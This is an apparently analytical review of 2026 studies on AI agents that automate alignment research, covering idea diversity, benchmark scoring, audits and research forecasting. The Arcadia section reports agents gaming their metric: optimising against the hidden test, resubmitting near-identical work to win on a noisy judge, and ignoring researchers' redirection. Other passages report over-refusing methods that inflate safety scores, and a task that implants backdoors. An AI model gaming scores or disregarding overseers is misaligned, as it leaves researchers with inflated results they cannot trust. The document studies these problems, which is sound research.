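In their August 2026 study of AARs working on ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues found, by contrast, that how broadly agents explored didn't correlate with how well they did. Most teams settled on one mechanism partway through. Entropy stayed near half its maximum and drifted slightly down, while scores kept rising. This may be because these problems already had good published solutions. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, 98% of the methods followed a single published approach. Early agreement does little harm if the chosen method works, but the published methods for the weak-to-strong problem had reached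 only 0.23. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### Specific ideas did worse than vague directions

A direction such as "use interpretability tools" leaves the agent free to find a version that works. A prior-motivated candidate is usually more specific, which makes it closer to the ideas that Claude wrote in detail before Wen and colleagues' agents started. That pool of ideas made the agents do much worse.

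Wen and colleagues blame a lack of variety as well as the computing time lost on ideas that sounded principled but failed. Much like the undirected team's work, the pool was heavily skewed towards a few directions, such as self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it.

Wen and colleagues saw this pattern repeatedly in development runs, but they didn't validate it in a full-scale experiment and report no scores for it. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of detailed ideas from the effect of a skewed pool, which would hurt even if detailed ideas were harmless. Because Claude wrote the pool, the result may not apply to an idea that a human expert has good reasons for. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) reports that extra ideas from either AI or people didn't consistently help research agents, but those agents used GPT-4o, a much weaker model,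 and had trouble implementing ideas from any source. Chen and colleagues later started far stronger agents from human researchers' ideas and also found no benefit.

Requiring an agent to finish every idea it starts limits how many it can try, which can lower its chance of success. Suppose an agent has 80 hours, one idea in ten works, and developing an idea fully takes 10 hours. If it must finish every idea, it can try eight and has a 57% chance of finding one that works. If it can drop an idea after 2 hours, using a check that catches every bad idea but also rejects half of the good ones, it can try up to 36 ideas and its chance rises to 84%. Finishing every idea would be better only if the check rejected more than about three-quarters of the good ones.

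Exempting one idea from the check can still help, but only if the argument for it is strong. With the same numbers, giving an idea its full 10 hours improves the overall chance of success only if that idea has at least a 31% chance of working, about three times the ordinary chance. If many ideas that sound principled fail, few will meet that standard.

### Diagnosis before rejection

A more accurate early check would protect good ideas without an exemption, which is close to what Wen and colleagues recommend. They compared agents that choose their own next step with evolutionary search guided by PGR. They grant that evolutionary search can keep ideas varied, for instance by giving extra weight to neglected directions with low scores, but they object that it uses only the final score. The training logs, loss curve, gradient sizes and student's predictions may also help explain why a score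 is low.

Wen and colleagues give the example of runaway gradients. An agent could find this fault in the logs and fix it, whereas a search based only on scores might abandon the whole direction. They add that agents will get better at such repairs as language models improve, while a fixed selection rule won't. This argument is also based on development runs, and they report no experiment that isolates the effect of reading the logs.

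This contrast is overstated for some evolutionary systems. Eureka gives its language model feedback on how training went, and T-MAP analyses why attacks failed. But the feedback mainly shapes the next proposal, and both systems still use the score to choose which candidates to keep. The objection concerns that choice. A search could keep an archive of varied candidates and also require a diagnosis before it deletes one.

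Diagnosis before rejection is therefore a form of protection in its own right, alongside quotas, diversity rules and prior weights. It doesn't reserve a place or add to a score. An agent has to check whether a low score reflects the idea or a fault in the run before the search may drop the candidate. Suppose a theory recommends giving less weight to labels that the teacher was unsure about, and the first run scores badly:

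| What the logs show | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The gradients grew out of control | Lower the learning rate and run it again |
| Nearly all the weight fell on 1% of the examples | Correct the weighting and run it again |
| The weights were as intended and training was stable | Count the low score against the idea |

A good theory makes this easier because it predicts intermediate results as well as the final one. Here it specifies which examples should have low weights, so the agent can check whether they do. If an idea has no argument behind it, an agent can check for general faults but may not notice that the method isn't doing what its inventor intended.

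An agent can also test an idea's premise before training anything. In development runs, agents without a fixed workflow did this unprompted. They designed quick experiments that needed little compute and started full training only when the premise held. Agents that had to follow a set sequence of planning, coding and training rushed past this step and did worse.

Diagnosis takes time, but it may be worth it. In the 80-hour example, suppose that reading the logs and fixing faults adds an hour to each idea, and that the agent then wrongly rejects a tenth of good ideas instead of half. The agent can try at most 24 ideas instead of 36, but its chance of success rises from 84% to 90%. Diagnosis also helps good ideas that nobody has a theory for.

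The agents in the T5 failures had a separate debugging step and still ran out of time, which shows that an agent may keep working on a fault without ever fixing it. An agent can also nearly always find something to blame for a low score, and every rerun is another chance for noise to produce a high one. A search should therefore limit the number of repairs and require the agent to name the fault, with evidence from the logs, before it reruns the method. Leading rivals should get the same number of repairs, or the protected candidate may win only because it had more tuning.

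Some failures have a clear cause that an agent can't fix. Wen and colleagues report that directions involving reinforcement learning or in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt) mostly failed because the models were too small, and might work on more capable ones. The logs aren't enough to tell whether they would. The best an agent can do is record why each direction failed, so that someone with a larger model knows which ideas to try again.

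## Anthropic's August 2026 study: starting agents from human researchers' ideas

The directions in the April study were deliberately vague. In August, Chen and colleagues gave agents a complete training method written by an experienced researcher, which is much closer to a prior-motivated candidate, and told them to give it a fair try. Teams that started this way did no better than teams that chose their own starting point. The ideas were protected only at the beginning, which weakens the result as evidence against protection.

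### Ten failures and one score

The study covered sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, the team picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve.

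Four agents first wrote a survey of published methods. Five AARs, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Before each attempt, an AAR read the survey and a shared leaderboard and wrote a short paper describing its next method. The AAR then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, sent it to a separate evaluator, and posted the score and code for the others to use. The rules barred training on a stronger model's answers, so any gain had to come from the method.

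Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, and it is 0 if any benchmark fails to improve. With three benchmarks, it works like this:

| Method | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Overall score |
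|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 1% | 15% |

This makes it hard to win by exploiting a single benchmark, but it also penalizes untuned ideas. Method B may need only one small fix to match method C, yet it ranks with methods that do nothing. The evaluator also returned the share for each benchmark, so an agent that checked those shares could spot a near miss.

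The evaluator disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, school maths or ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues estimate that this check misses drops smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten reported methods passed, although they all lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

After the search, the team tested the leading methods on a held-out benchmark for each failure, then ran a trial on a larger model and audits with Petri. In a Petri audit, one AI model holds an adversarial conversation with the target model, and a judge rates the target's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The team used the held-out benchmark to choose which methods went on to the last two tests, so the Petri audits are a cleaner test of those methods than the benchmark is.

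The agents' best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For every failure, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The audit results also favoured the selected methods in nearly every case.

### Ideas that their authors could not revise

The human ideas came from 28 researchers. They averaged 2.5 years in technical AI safety, and all had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours for each. A submission had to specify the training objective, the data and how to generate it. The team implemented each idea as written and ran the training with three random seeds, but the researchers couldn't revise their ideas in response to the results.

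After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. For three of the failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the six human ideas averaged 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

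These figures compare first drafts with the best of about 150 attempts, so they are poor evidence about who has better ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat them as a direct comparison. They suggest a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

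The paper's wording has also become more careful. Its first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A revision dropped "Reliably", restricted the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and called the human methods "one-shot" in the abstract. The results of the experiments that started agents from human ideas didn't change.

### Thirty runs with a human idea and thirty without

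A fairer test lets someone develop the human idea. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from one human idea each and compared them with 30 unguided runs on the same failures and models. Every agent in a guided team received the same idea, with three instructions:

1. Implement the idea faithfully, fill in any missing details, and measure it before changing its core mechanism.
2. Improve it by tuning its settings, fixing the parts that hurt a benchmark and adding compatible techniques.
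3. Use other ideas freely, and switch to a different mechanism if one clearly wins after the human idea has had "a fair, well-diagnosed try".

This comes close to diagnosis before rejection, which Wen and colleagues favour. But the agents decided for themselves what counted as fair, and the instructions set no minimum number of trials.

Guided and unguided runs reached similar scores. The pooled comparison deserves more weight than the results for individual failures, because there were seven runs of each kind for jailbreaks but only one of each for power seeking.

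The lack of a difference may mean that the agents developed the human ideas until they were about as good as their own, or that they dropped those ideas early and carried on like the unguided teams. The final scores don't show which happened. The agents might also have found much the same ideas anyway, and there is some evidence for this. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared a core mechanism, training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer honestly without pressure. The human version concentrated on prompts where the model gave in. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting true ones.

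The unguided teams had also read the literature survey, which probably contained the sources of many of the human ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore say that the experiment tests whether it matters who sets the initial direction, not whether human ideas help.

The result is mildly encouraging for protecting theory-motivated candidates. The guided teams had to spend some of their early trials on someone else's idea, with no detectable harm to their final scores. A few faithful attempts at one idea take up only a small part of a run of 150 methods.

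### Five ideas against one

Giving all five agents the same idea might waste the chance to explore several. The researchers tested this on jailbreaks with seven runs of each of three types of agent team: one with no human idea, one with a single shared idea, and one with a different idea for each agent. They drew the five different ideas at random from the seven that people had proposed for this failure.

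Anthropic sorted the methods into eight families and measured idea entropy over windows of eleven methods. Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits, equivalent to 3.7 equally popular families, while teams with a shared idea began at 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. The five-idea teams lost this advantage within about 20 methods, or four per agent. In the second half of the runs, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, about the entropy of a window in which ten of the eleven methods belong to one family.

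The average scores of the three types of team stayed within one another's uncertainty intervals throughout, and the unguided teams finished with the highest average. Chen and colleagues conclude that the different starting ideas didn't help because the teams converged anyway.

So the experiment tested a brief period of variety. It guaranteed that each idea entered the search and encouraged a few early trials, but it reserved no share of the later trials. A quota might have required each agent to spend half its trials on its assigned idea. In a run of 150 methods, every idea would then have received at least 15 attempts. Those attempts, 75 in total, would have replaced work on the family of methods the teams otherwise preferred, and nobody has tested whether that would be worthwhile. The experiment also drew its ideas at random rather than selecting those with the strongest arguments.

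The shared leaderboard probably sped up the convergence. Agents started a fresh session for each method and checked the leaderboard before proposing it, so they could always see the current winner and copy its code. Hiding the results might preserve variety, but it could also slow progress. In one run on sycophancy without the forum or leaderboard, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% in the standard setup. Chen and colleagues caution that results varied more between repeats of the same condition than between conditions.

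### A filter for novelty

Another experiment protected unfamiliar ideas by rejecting familiar ones before training. A judge model with web search rated, from 1 to 100, how surprising each proposal would be to a researcher who knew the literature. The search trained a method only if its proposal scored above 60, and agents could keep submitting new proposals until one passed. This is a diversity rule, but it compares candidates with published work instead of with each other.

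The team ran the filter on two failures and compared the best method with the one from the ordinary search:

| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise rating without filter | 39 | 42 |
| Surprise rating with filter | 64 | 66 |
| Gap closed without filter | 23% | 41% |
| Gap closed with filter | 34% | 41% |
| Petri audit with filter | Less safe than without, and only slightly safer than the untrained model | Much safer than without |

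On sycophancy, the more surprising method scored better but did worse in the audit. On power seeking, the two methods scored the same, but the more surprising one was much safer. Ranking these methods by score alone would have led to the wrong choice for sycophancy and given no basis for choosing on power seeking.

Two filtered runs are too few to show whether novelty generally helps. The 11-point gain on sycophancy could be partly luck, given how much repeated runs on that failure varied. The filter would also be a poor way to protect theory-motivated ideas, because it would probably have rejected the human ideas for these two failures, which had surprise ratings of 36 and 41.

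### One method per failure

Without a filter, the agents mostly settled on methods that were already prominent in the literature. For seven of the ten failures, a single type of training accounted for at least 88% of the proposals. On power seeking, for example, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it scored better.

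Chen and colleagues observe that runs reached about 80% of their final score in their first quarter, and describe this exploratory phase as the productive part of a run. The timing is weak evidence for this claim, because the best score so far nearly always rises fastest at the start. If 150 scores were random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the best of the first 37 would average about 80% of the best of all 150. Variety also changed little over the runs, so it can't easily explain why progress slowed.

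Convergence does more harm when some families have much higher ceilings than others. In a case study on sycophancy, the team restricted what the agents could try:

| What the agents could use | Most of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning with any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a term that ties the model to a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

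More than 150 attempts at supervised fine-tuning never got past 4.5%, while adding one mechanism quadrupled the result. If a search had settled on supervised fine-tuning too early, more trials would have helped very little, and reserving a place for the other mechanism would have been valuable. In practice, the agents adopted the extra mechanism as soon as the rules allowed it, and 84% of their valid methods used it. They might have been slower to adopt a mechanism that nobody had published. Each condition had only one run, and the team didn't audit the results.

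Restrictions of this kind can also keep a theory out of the search altogether. In an early test on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. To keep each attempt quick, the team let the agent create training data but not new training methods, so the agent couldn't have tried a new training objective, however good the argument for it.

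### Winners on a single benchmark

The team also tested a search that used only one benchmark. On prompt injection, the winner closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the agents had optimised, but the changes on two others were −11.9% and 2.0%. It would have scored 0 under the usual geometric mean of the three benchmarks.

The method generalised, but very unevenly. It closed 69.4% of the gap on a fourth benchmark, in which an AI agent uses tools, so Chen and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that it exploited features of one benchmark instead of fixing the failure. The score used in the search did not indicate where the method would fail.

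A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its team's benchmark, but the teams' winners showed almost no average improvement on the scores they hadn't optimised. This average combined two safety scores with a check on whether the model still answered harmless requests, so more refusals could have offset a safety gain.

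Methods could easily raise their scores by refusing more requests. On one benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. The same thing happened when twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of unsafe behaviour together in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring method reached 48 out of 100 but refused too many harmless requests, and the best method that passed every check scored 22.

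For a well-argued candidate, the choice of benchmarks can therefore matter more than its place in the ranking. Suppose a theory leads to a method that closes 20% of the gap on every benchmark. If the search uses only the prompt-injection winner's best benchmark, the method loses to that winner by 50 percentage points. If it uses all three benchmarks from that comparison, the method wins. A reserved place would keep the method in the search under the narrow score, but a broader score would rank it correctly without one.

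### What keeping a median method costs

Even several benchmarks are still a proxy score. To see how well the ranking matched the audits, Chen and colleagues ran 100 Petri audits on each of four methods from different positions on the leaderboard, for two of the failures. Lower scores are safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
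| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Replacing the winner with the median method would not have measurably worsened results on deception. On prompt injection, it would have lost 0.4 points of a total improvement of 6.6. Giving a place to one of the lowest-ranked methods would have hurt results much more, since on deception the one near the bottom did worse than no training.

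These numbers support auditing a few middle-ranked candidates that have a good argument behind them. An extra audit is also a much smaller commitment than reserving a share of the training runs. But each deception score is uncertain by about 0.6 points, so the winner could be anywhere from about 0.7 points safer than the median method to 1.1 points less safe.

Chen and colleagues present the flattening as an open question and offer three explanations. Beyond some point, higher benchmark scores may not bring safer behaviour. In that case, middle-ranked methods are about as good as the winners, and keeping them sacrifices almost nothing. Alternatively, small models and 30-minute training runs may limit how safe any method can make the model, and larger models and longer runs might reveal a difference that these audits couldn't. Or each proportional increase in score may bring a similar improvement,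 in which case the gains aren't flattening. With only four methods for each of two failures, the data can't show which explanation is right.

The audited methods had all passed the capability check and scored above zero, so a promising but untuned candidate like method B in the first table would not have been among them. The audits can therefore help estimate how worthwhile it is to keep a place for a mediocre candidate, but not for one whose score the scoring rule has reduced to zero.

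### Why April and August differ

In April, assigning a different direction to each agent gave faster progress and a higher final score. In August, assigning a different human idea to each agent made no clear difference. The experiments differed in many ways:

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A vague direction | A complete method from a human researcher |
| Agents | Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 | Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 |
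| Teams per condition | 1 | 7 in the jailbreak experiment |
| Problem | Existing methods recovered only 0.23 of the gap | Well-studied failures, with a survey of published methods |
| Variety between agents | Lasted | Gone within about 20 methods |

Chance could explain much of the difference, since the April study had only one team per condition. Unlike the April study, the August study also included teams whose agents all started from the same idea, which helps separate the value of a suggestion from the value of having several. The August result deserves more weight on whether starting directions generally help, although it applies most directly to problems like those it tested.

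The type of problem probably matters too. For the August failures, every team could find methods that worked through the literature survey, so a human idea could add less. Runs on sycophancy without internet access fit this explanation. The best method closed 29.4% of the gap when the agents had the survey and 20.7% when they didn't, though again with only one run each. Published methods worked poorly on the April problem, so a good starting direction could help more there.

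Agent ability may also have mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 may need less guidance than Opus 4.6, but no experiment compared the two on the same problem. The difference between the effects of vague directions and detailed ideas is harder to interpret. In April's development runs, a pool of detailed ideas written by Claude made the agents do much worse, whereas August's human ideas did no visible harm. The human ideas may have been better, or allowing the agents to abandon them may have limited the damage.

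For protecting candidates, the most important difference between the April and August studies is how long the variety lasted. The August teams lost their extra variety almost immediately, so if lasting variety is why April's directed team did better, the August study never tested what worked. The two studies' entropy figures aren't comparable, because the April study measured the spread of agents at one moment and the August study measured the spread of recent methods. But the August teams clearly converged, however they started.

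Running several teams on the April problem could settle much of this. Some would get no directions, some would get different directions without further protection, and some would have to keep a minimum share of trials for each direction until the end. A team whose members all started from the same good direction would show how much of any gain came from the suggestion itself. The comparison would also be worth running on a failure with no established solution. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that researchers can already measure, and new or rare failures may have neither a benchmark to optimise nor a literature for the agents to draw on.

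## Arcadia's runs and TASTE: how reliable scores and prior judgments are

Protecting a well-argued candidate means letting a prior judgment overrule a score to some extent. How much weight the judgment should get depends on how reliable the judgment and the score are. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that neither is very reliable.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

*automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a 2026 post from the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, describes three runs in which four to six Claude agents worked on a task together. The agents knew the scoring metric and could read one another's work. They submitted findings, each with a hypothesis and a result. The system scored every submission on a hidden test and posted the score to a leaderboard. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

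Arcadia's agents saw their scores on the hidden test and used them to choose their next step, so the test was a validation set, although Arcadia calls it held-out.

The first task was to teach a model invented bundles of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could infer a bundle's missing concepts from the rest. Scores climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The team then looked at "check-ins", in which they branched an agent's conversation partway through and asked the agent about its current goal. One agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor. Another had stopped using the public test and was optimising directly against the hidden one. A third had decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and had submitted near-identical versions of a method more than ten times in a row.

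The same habit dominated another run, in which the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. A language model judged the result. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, because the agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of a lucky score. When the researchers told them to go back to research, they mostly kept following the original instruction to maximise the score. A second run with a different Claude model went similarly. The team acknowledges that assigning the conclusion in advance may have encouraged this behaviour.

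In the run the team considered most successful, the agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) and make it survive later fine-tuning. The metric saturated almost immediately, so it could no longer rank the methods. The agents then invented harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make the backdoor last. A repeat with one fewer agent went similarly. Arcadia's explanation is that the agents had no score left to chase, so they pursued the purpose of the task.

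That is possible, but the three tasks were very different, and there is some evidence against removing scores in general. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight machine-learning tasks while a separate coding agent carried them out. They also ran four of the tasks with the metric and validation scores hidden. The two models tested both built their own evaluations, as Arcadia's agents had, but their efficiency relative to human experts fell by about half. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant.

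### The highest of 150 scores

Resubmitting the same work exploits the bias that inflated the best score in the August study by Chen and colleagues, which grows with the number of scores. Suppose a search tests 150 equally good candidates once each, and the noise in their scores follows a normal distribution. The chance that a single score is less than z standard deviations above the true value is Φ(z), so the chance that all 150 scores are below that level is Φ(z)¹⁵⁰. This reaches 50% when z is 2.6. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the winner will typically score about 8 points above its true value.

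| Number of scores | Expected excess of the highest, in standard deviations of noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 2.2 |
| 150 | 2.6 |

An agent that submits one unchanged method ten times can thus expect its best score to be 1.5 standard deviations above the method's average. When candidates differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, but its score is still biased upward. If half the variance in scores reflects true quality, the best of 150 candidates scores about 1.9 standard deviations of noise above its true quality.

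This puts a favoured idea that gets only one test at a serious disadvantage. Suppose its true quality is one standard deviation of noise above that of 150 rivals, which are all equally good. Its score would beat that of a single rival tested once 76% of the time, but would beat the highest of the 150 scores only about 6% of the time.

The same thing happens to families of methods when a search concentrates on one of them. If one family has had 140 attempts and another ten, luck alone gives the larger family's best score an expected advantage of about 1.1 standard deviations. Comparing the best of ten attempts from each family removes that advantage. Giving both families the same number of trials from the start also removes it, and gives the smaller family time for tuning.

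A fresh retest is simpler if the search is already over. The researcher runs the leader and the favoured idea again and ignores their original scores, because averaging the leader's old score with one new one would keep half of the bias. With one new run each, the better idea in the example wins 76% of the time, and with four each, it wins 92% of the time. Those eight runs would add about 5% to a 150-run search. Retesting can't help an idea that is badly tuned or that the metric measures poorly.

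Researchers can also measure the noise in scores before the search starts. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the strongest human experts in their study did this in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than the spread they had measured. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A search that does what the experts did will drop fewer good ideas over random differences in score.

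### Errors that reviewers miss

Human review is a natural second check on a score, but it has a selection problem of its own. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if the agents doing the research have no intention of deceiving anyone. The argument has four main steps:

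1. Nobody can safely release a powerful AI system just to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers have to rely on proxies and judge what they imply.
2. People make systematic mistakes in judgments of this kind.
3. Training agents on human approval rewards work that looks correct, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice.
4. In most fields, later failures expose such errors. In alignment, the first failure could be a catastrophe.

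They add that agents with the same weights and training data tend to make related mistakes. Ten papers that support the same conclusion may all depend on one false assumption, which makes them much weaker evidence than ten independent papers.

Step 3 is about training, but choosing among finished candidates can have the same effect. Suppose 100 candidates include 20 with an obvious flaw and 20 with a subtle one, and reviewers reject 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Of the 80 candidates that pass, two have obvious flaws and 18 have subtle ones. The review has lowered the share of flawed candidates from 40% to 25%, but it has raised the share of flaws that are subtle from 50% to 90%. The size of this effect in real alignment research is unknown. Bowkis and colleagues mostly argue for it rather than measure it, and they grant that many errors by current models are still fairly easy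 to catch.

The argument applies somewhat differently to protected candidates, which skip the review. In this example, each has a 40% chance of being flawed, compared with 25% for a candidate that passes the review, but half of those flaws are obvious and a later check would probably find them. Skipping a selection step therefore does less harm if the later check eventually happens.

However, choosing which candidate to protect because its argument is persuasive is also a form of selection. If a language model writes 30 equally good theories and a researcher backs the most convincing one, the researcher will overestimate it by about two standard deviations of the noise in their judgment. The chosen theory's flaws will tend to be the kind that researchers overlook in an argument. If agents then tune it against the benchmark for 50 rounds, it will also pick up flaws that the benchmark can't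 detect. The candidate least affected by selection is one that somebody argued for before the search began and that has had few revisions since.

Correlated mistakes are also a reason to be careful with quotas. Reserving ten places for versions of one theory protects against bad luck in testing, but if the theory is false, all ten will fail.

### TASTE: whether researchers agree

A prior weight is useful only if the judgment behind it is better than chance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. To build the test, they first had to measure how often researchers agreed with each other.

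Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about safety problems. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched that of another only 53% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence, but it was below 50% for the others, which were the large majority. Baig and colleagues therefore used three filters to select pairs for the benchmark:

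- A researcher had to report strong confidence in the scores of both proposals after discussion.
- That researcher's two scores had to differ by at least two points.
- No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. Without this limit, a single proposal would have been in 40 of 166.

This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. To estimate human performance, the team compared each pair again, using one score per proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the first researcher. The same proposal came out ahead 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

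The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, and almost all the others were close to chance. Models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, which the researchers had been told not to focus on. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

The 77% agreement figure applies only to pairs that the team selected because one proposal seemed clearly better, so it overstates how much researchers agree in general. More importantly, it doesn't measure success, since nobody carried out the proposals. If researchers share a mistaken belief about which techniques work, a model could match their preferences perfectly and still pick the worse proposals. According to Baig and colleagues, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as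 how well a technique would generalise. Experiments could settle some of those, but not the 21% that came from researchers weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Other studies have compared prior judgments with results. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out an idea about how to prompt language models. A language model had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Reviewers scored the ideas before the work began, and a new group of reviewers scored the finished projects.

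Before anyone tried the ideas, reviewers rated their expected effectiveness on a ten-point scale, giving the AI ideas 6.0 and the human ideas 4.8. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 4.1 and the human ideas still scored 4.8. The correlation between an idea's effectiveness scores before and after was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. With only 24 AI ideas, the true correlation for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54, so reviewers' early judgments could still be moderately useful, but the study gives no support for relying on them heavily.

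In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked groups of five experts to judge which of two published ideas had performed better, when the result was already known. Across 45 pairs from language-processing research, the majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. There was hardly any consensus within the groups. Experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but each expert's own vote counts towards that majority, so five people tossing coins would agree with theirs 69% of the time.

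A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search for papers did better, scoring 64.4% on the same 45 pairs and 77% on the full test of 1,585. On 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, which are closer to what an automated search produces, it was right 63.6% of the time. Without the training, GPT-4.1 performed at about chance.

Later results are better. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), models had to pick the better of two ideas taken from public leaderboards. GPT-5 was right 61.1% of the time, and a much smaller model trained for the task was right 77.1% of the time.

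In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would raise or lower the score 82% of the time. Its predictions shared about half their variance with the actual changes (R² = 0.49). Under a simple normal model, picking the idea with the best forecast achieves √R² of the gain from picking the truly best idea, or 70% here. The reviewers' correlation of 0.17 would achieve 17%.

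The 82% probably overstates how well a model would do in a real search. The team asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, and telling those from changes meant to help must be easier than ranking ideas that were all meant to help. Opus 5.5 also saw the code for each change. Its accuracy varied a lot between tasks, with an R² of 0.94 on one and 0.39 on another.

In a search, the agents would be ranking their own ideas. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose 415 small experiments based on recent papers, forecast the results and rank the experiments. A separate agent then attempted every experiment. The forecasts were more accurate than a simple base rate. An agent's first choice was also the experiment that AI auditors later valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment that the agent had written first matched the auditors' top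 choice about as often, and it was often an obvious next step. A prior weight based on such rankings might therefore mostly protect familiar ideas, which need protection least.

Experts may know when to trust their forecasts. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the outcomes of natural science experiments, experts were right about 20% of the time overall, but 80% of the time when they considered the outcome predictable and 5% when they considered it unpredictable. If the same holds for alignment research, this supports giving confident judgments a larger prior weight.

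### How large a prior weight the evidence supports

A forecaster's accuracy can be converted into a likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster picks the better of two ideas 64.4% of the time, regardless of which one is better. If A is better, the chance that the forecaster picks A is 0.644, and if B is better, it is 0.356. A forecast for A therefore multiplies the odds in its favour by

0.644 / 0.356 ≈ 1.8

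The same calculation for the other results gives:

| Forecaster | Study | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | Wen and colleagues (2025) | 48.9% | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | Mule and colleagues | 61.1% | 1.6 |
| Trained GPT-4.1, unpublished ideas | Wen and colleagues (2025) | 63.6% | 1.7 |
| Small model trained for the task | Mule and colleagues | 77.1% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Bansal and colleagues | 82% | 4.6 |

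TASTE's 77% doesn't belong in this table because it isn't a success rate. An expert would need to be 91% accurate to justify a preference of 10 to 1, the most that HapBO allows, and 99% accurate to justify 100 to 1. No forecaster in the table is close to either level of accuracy.

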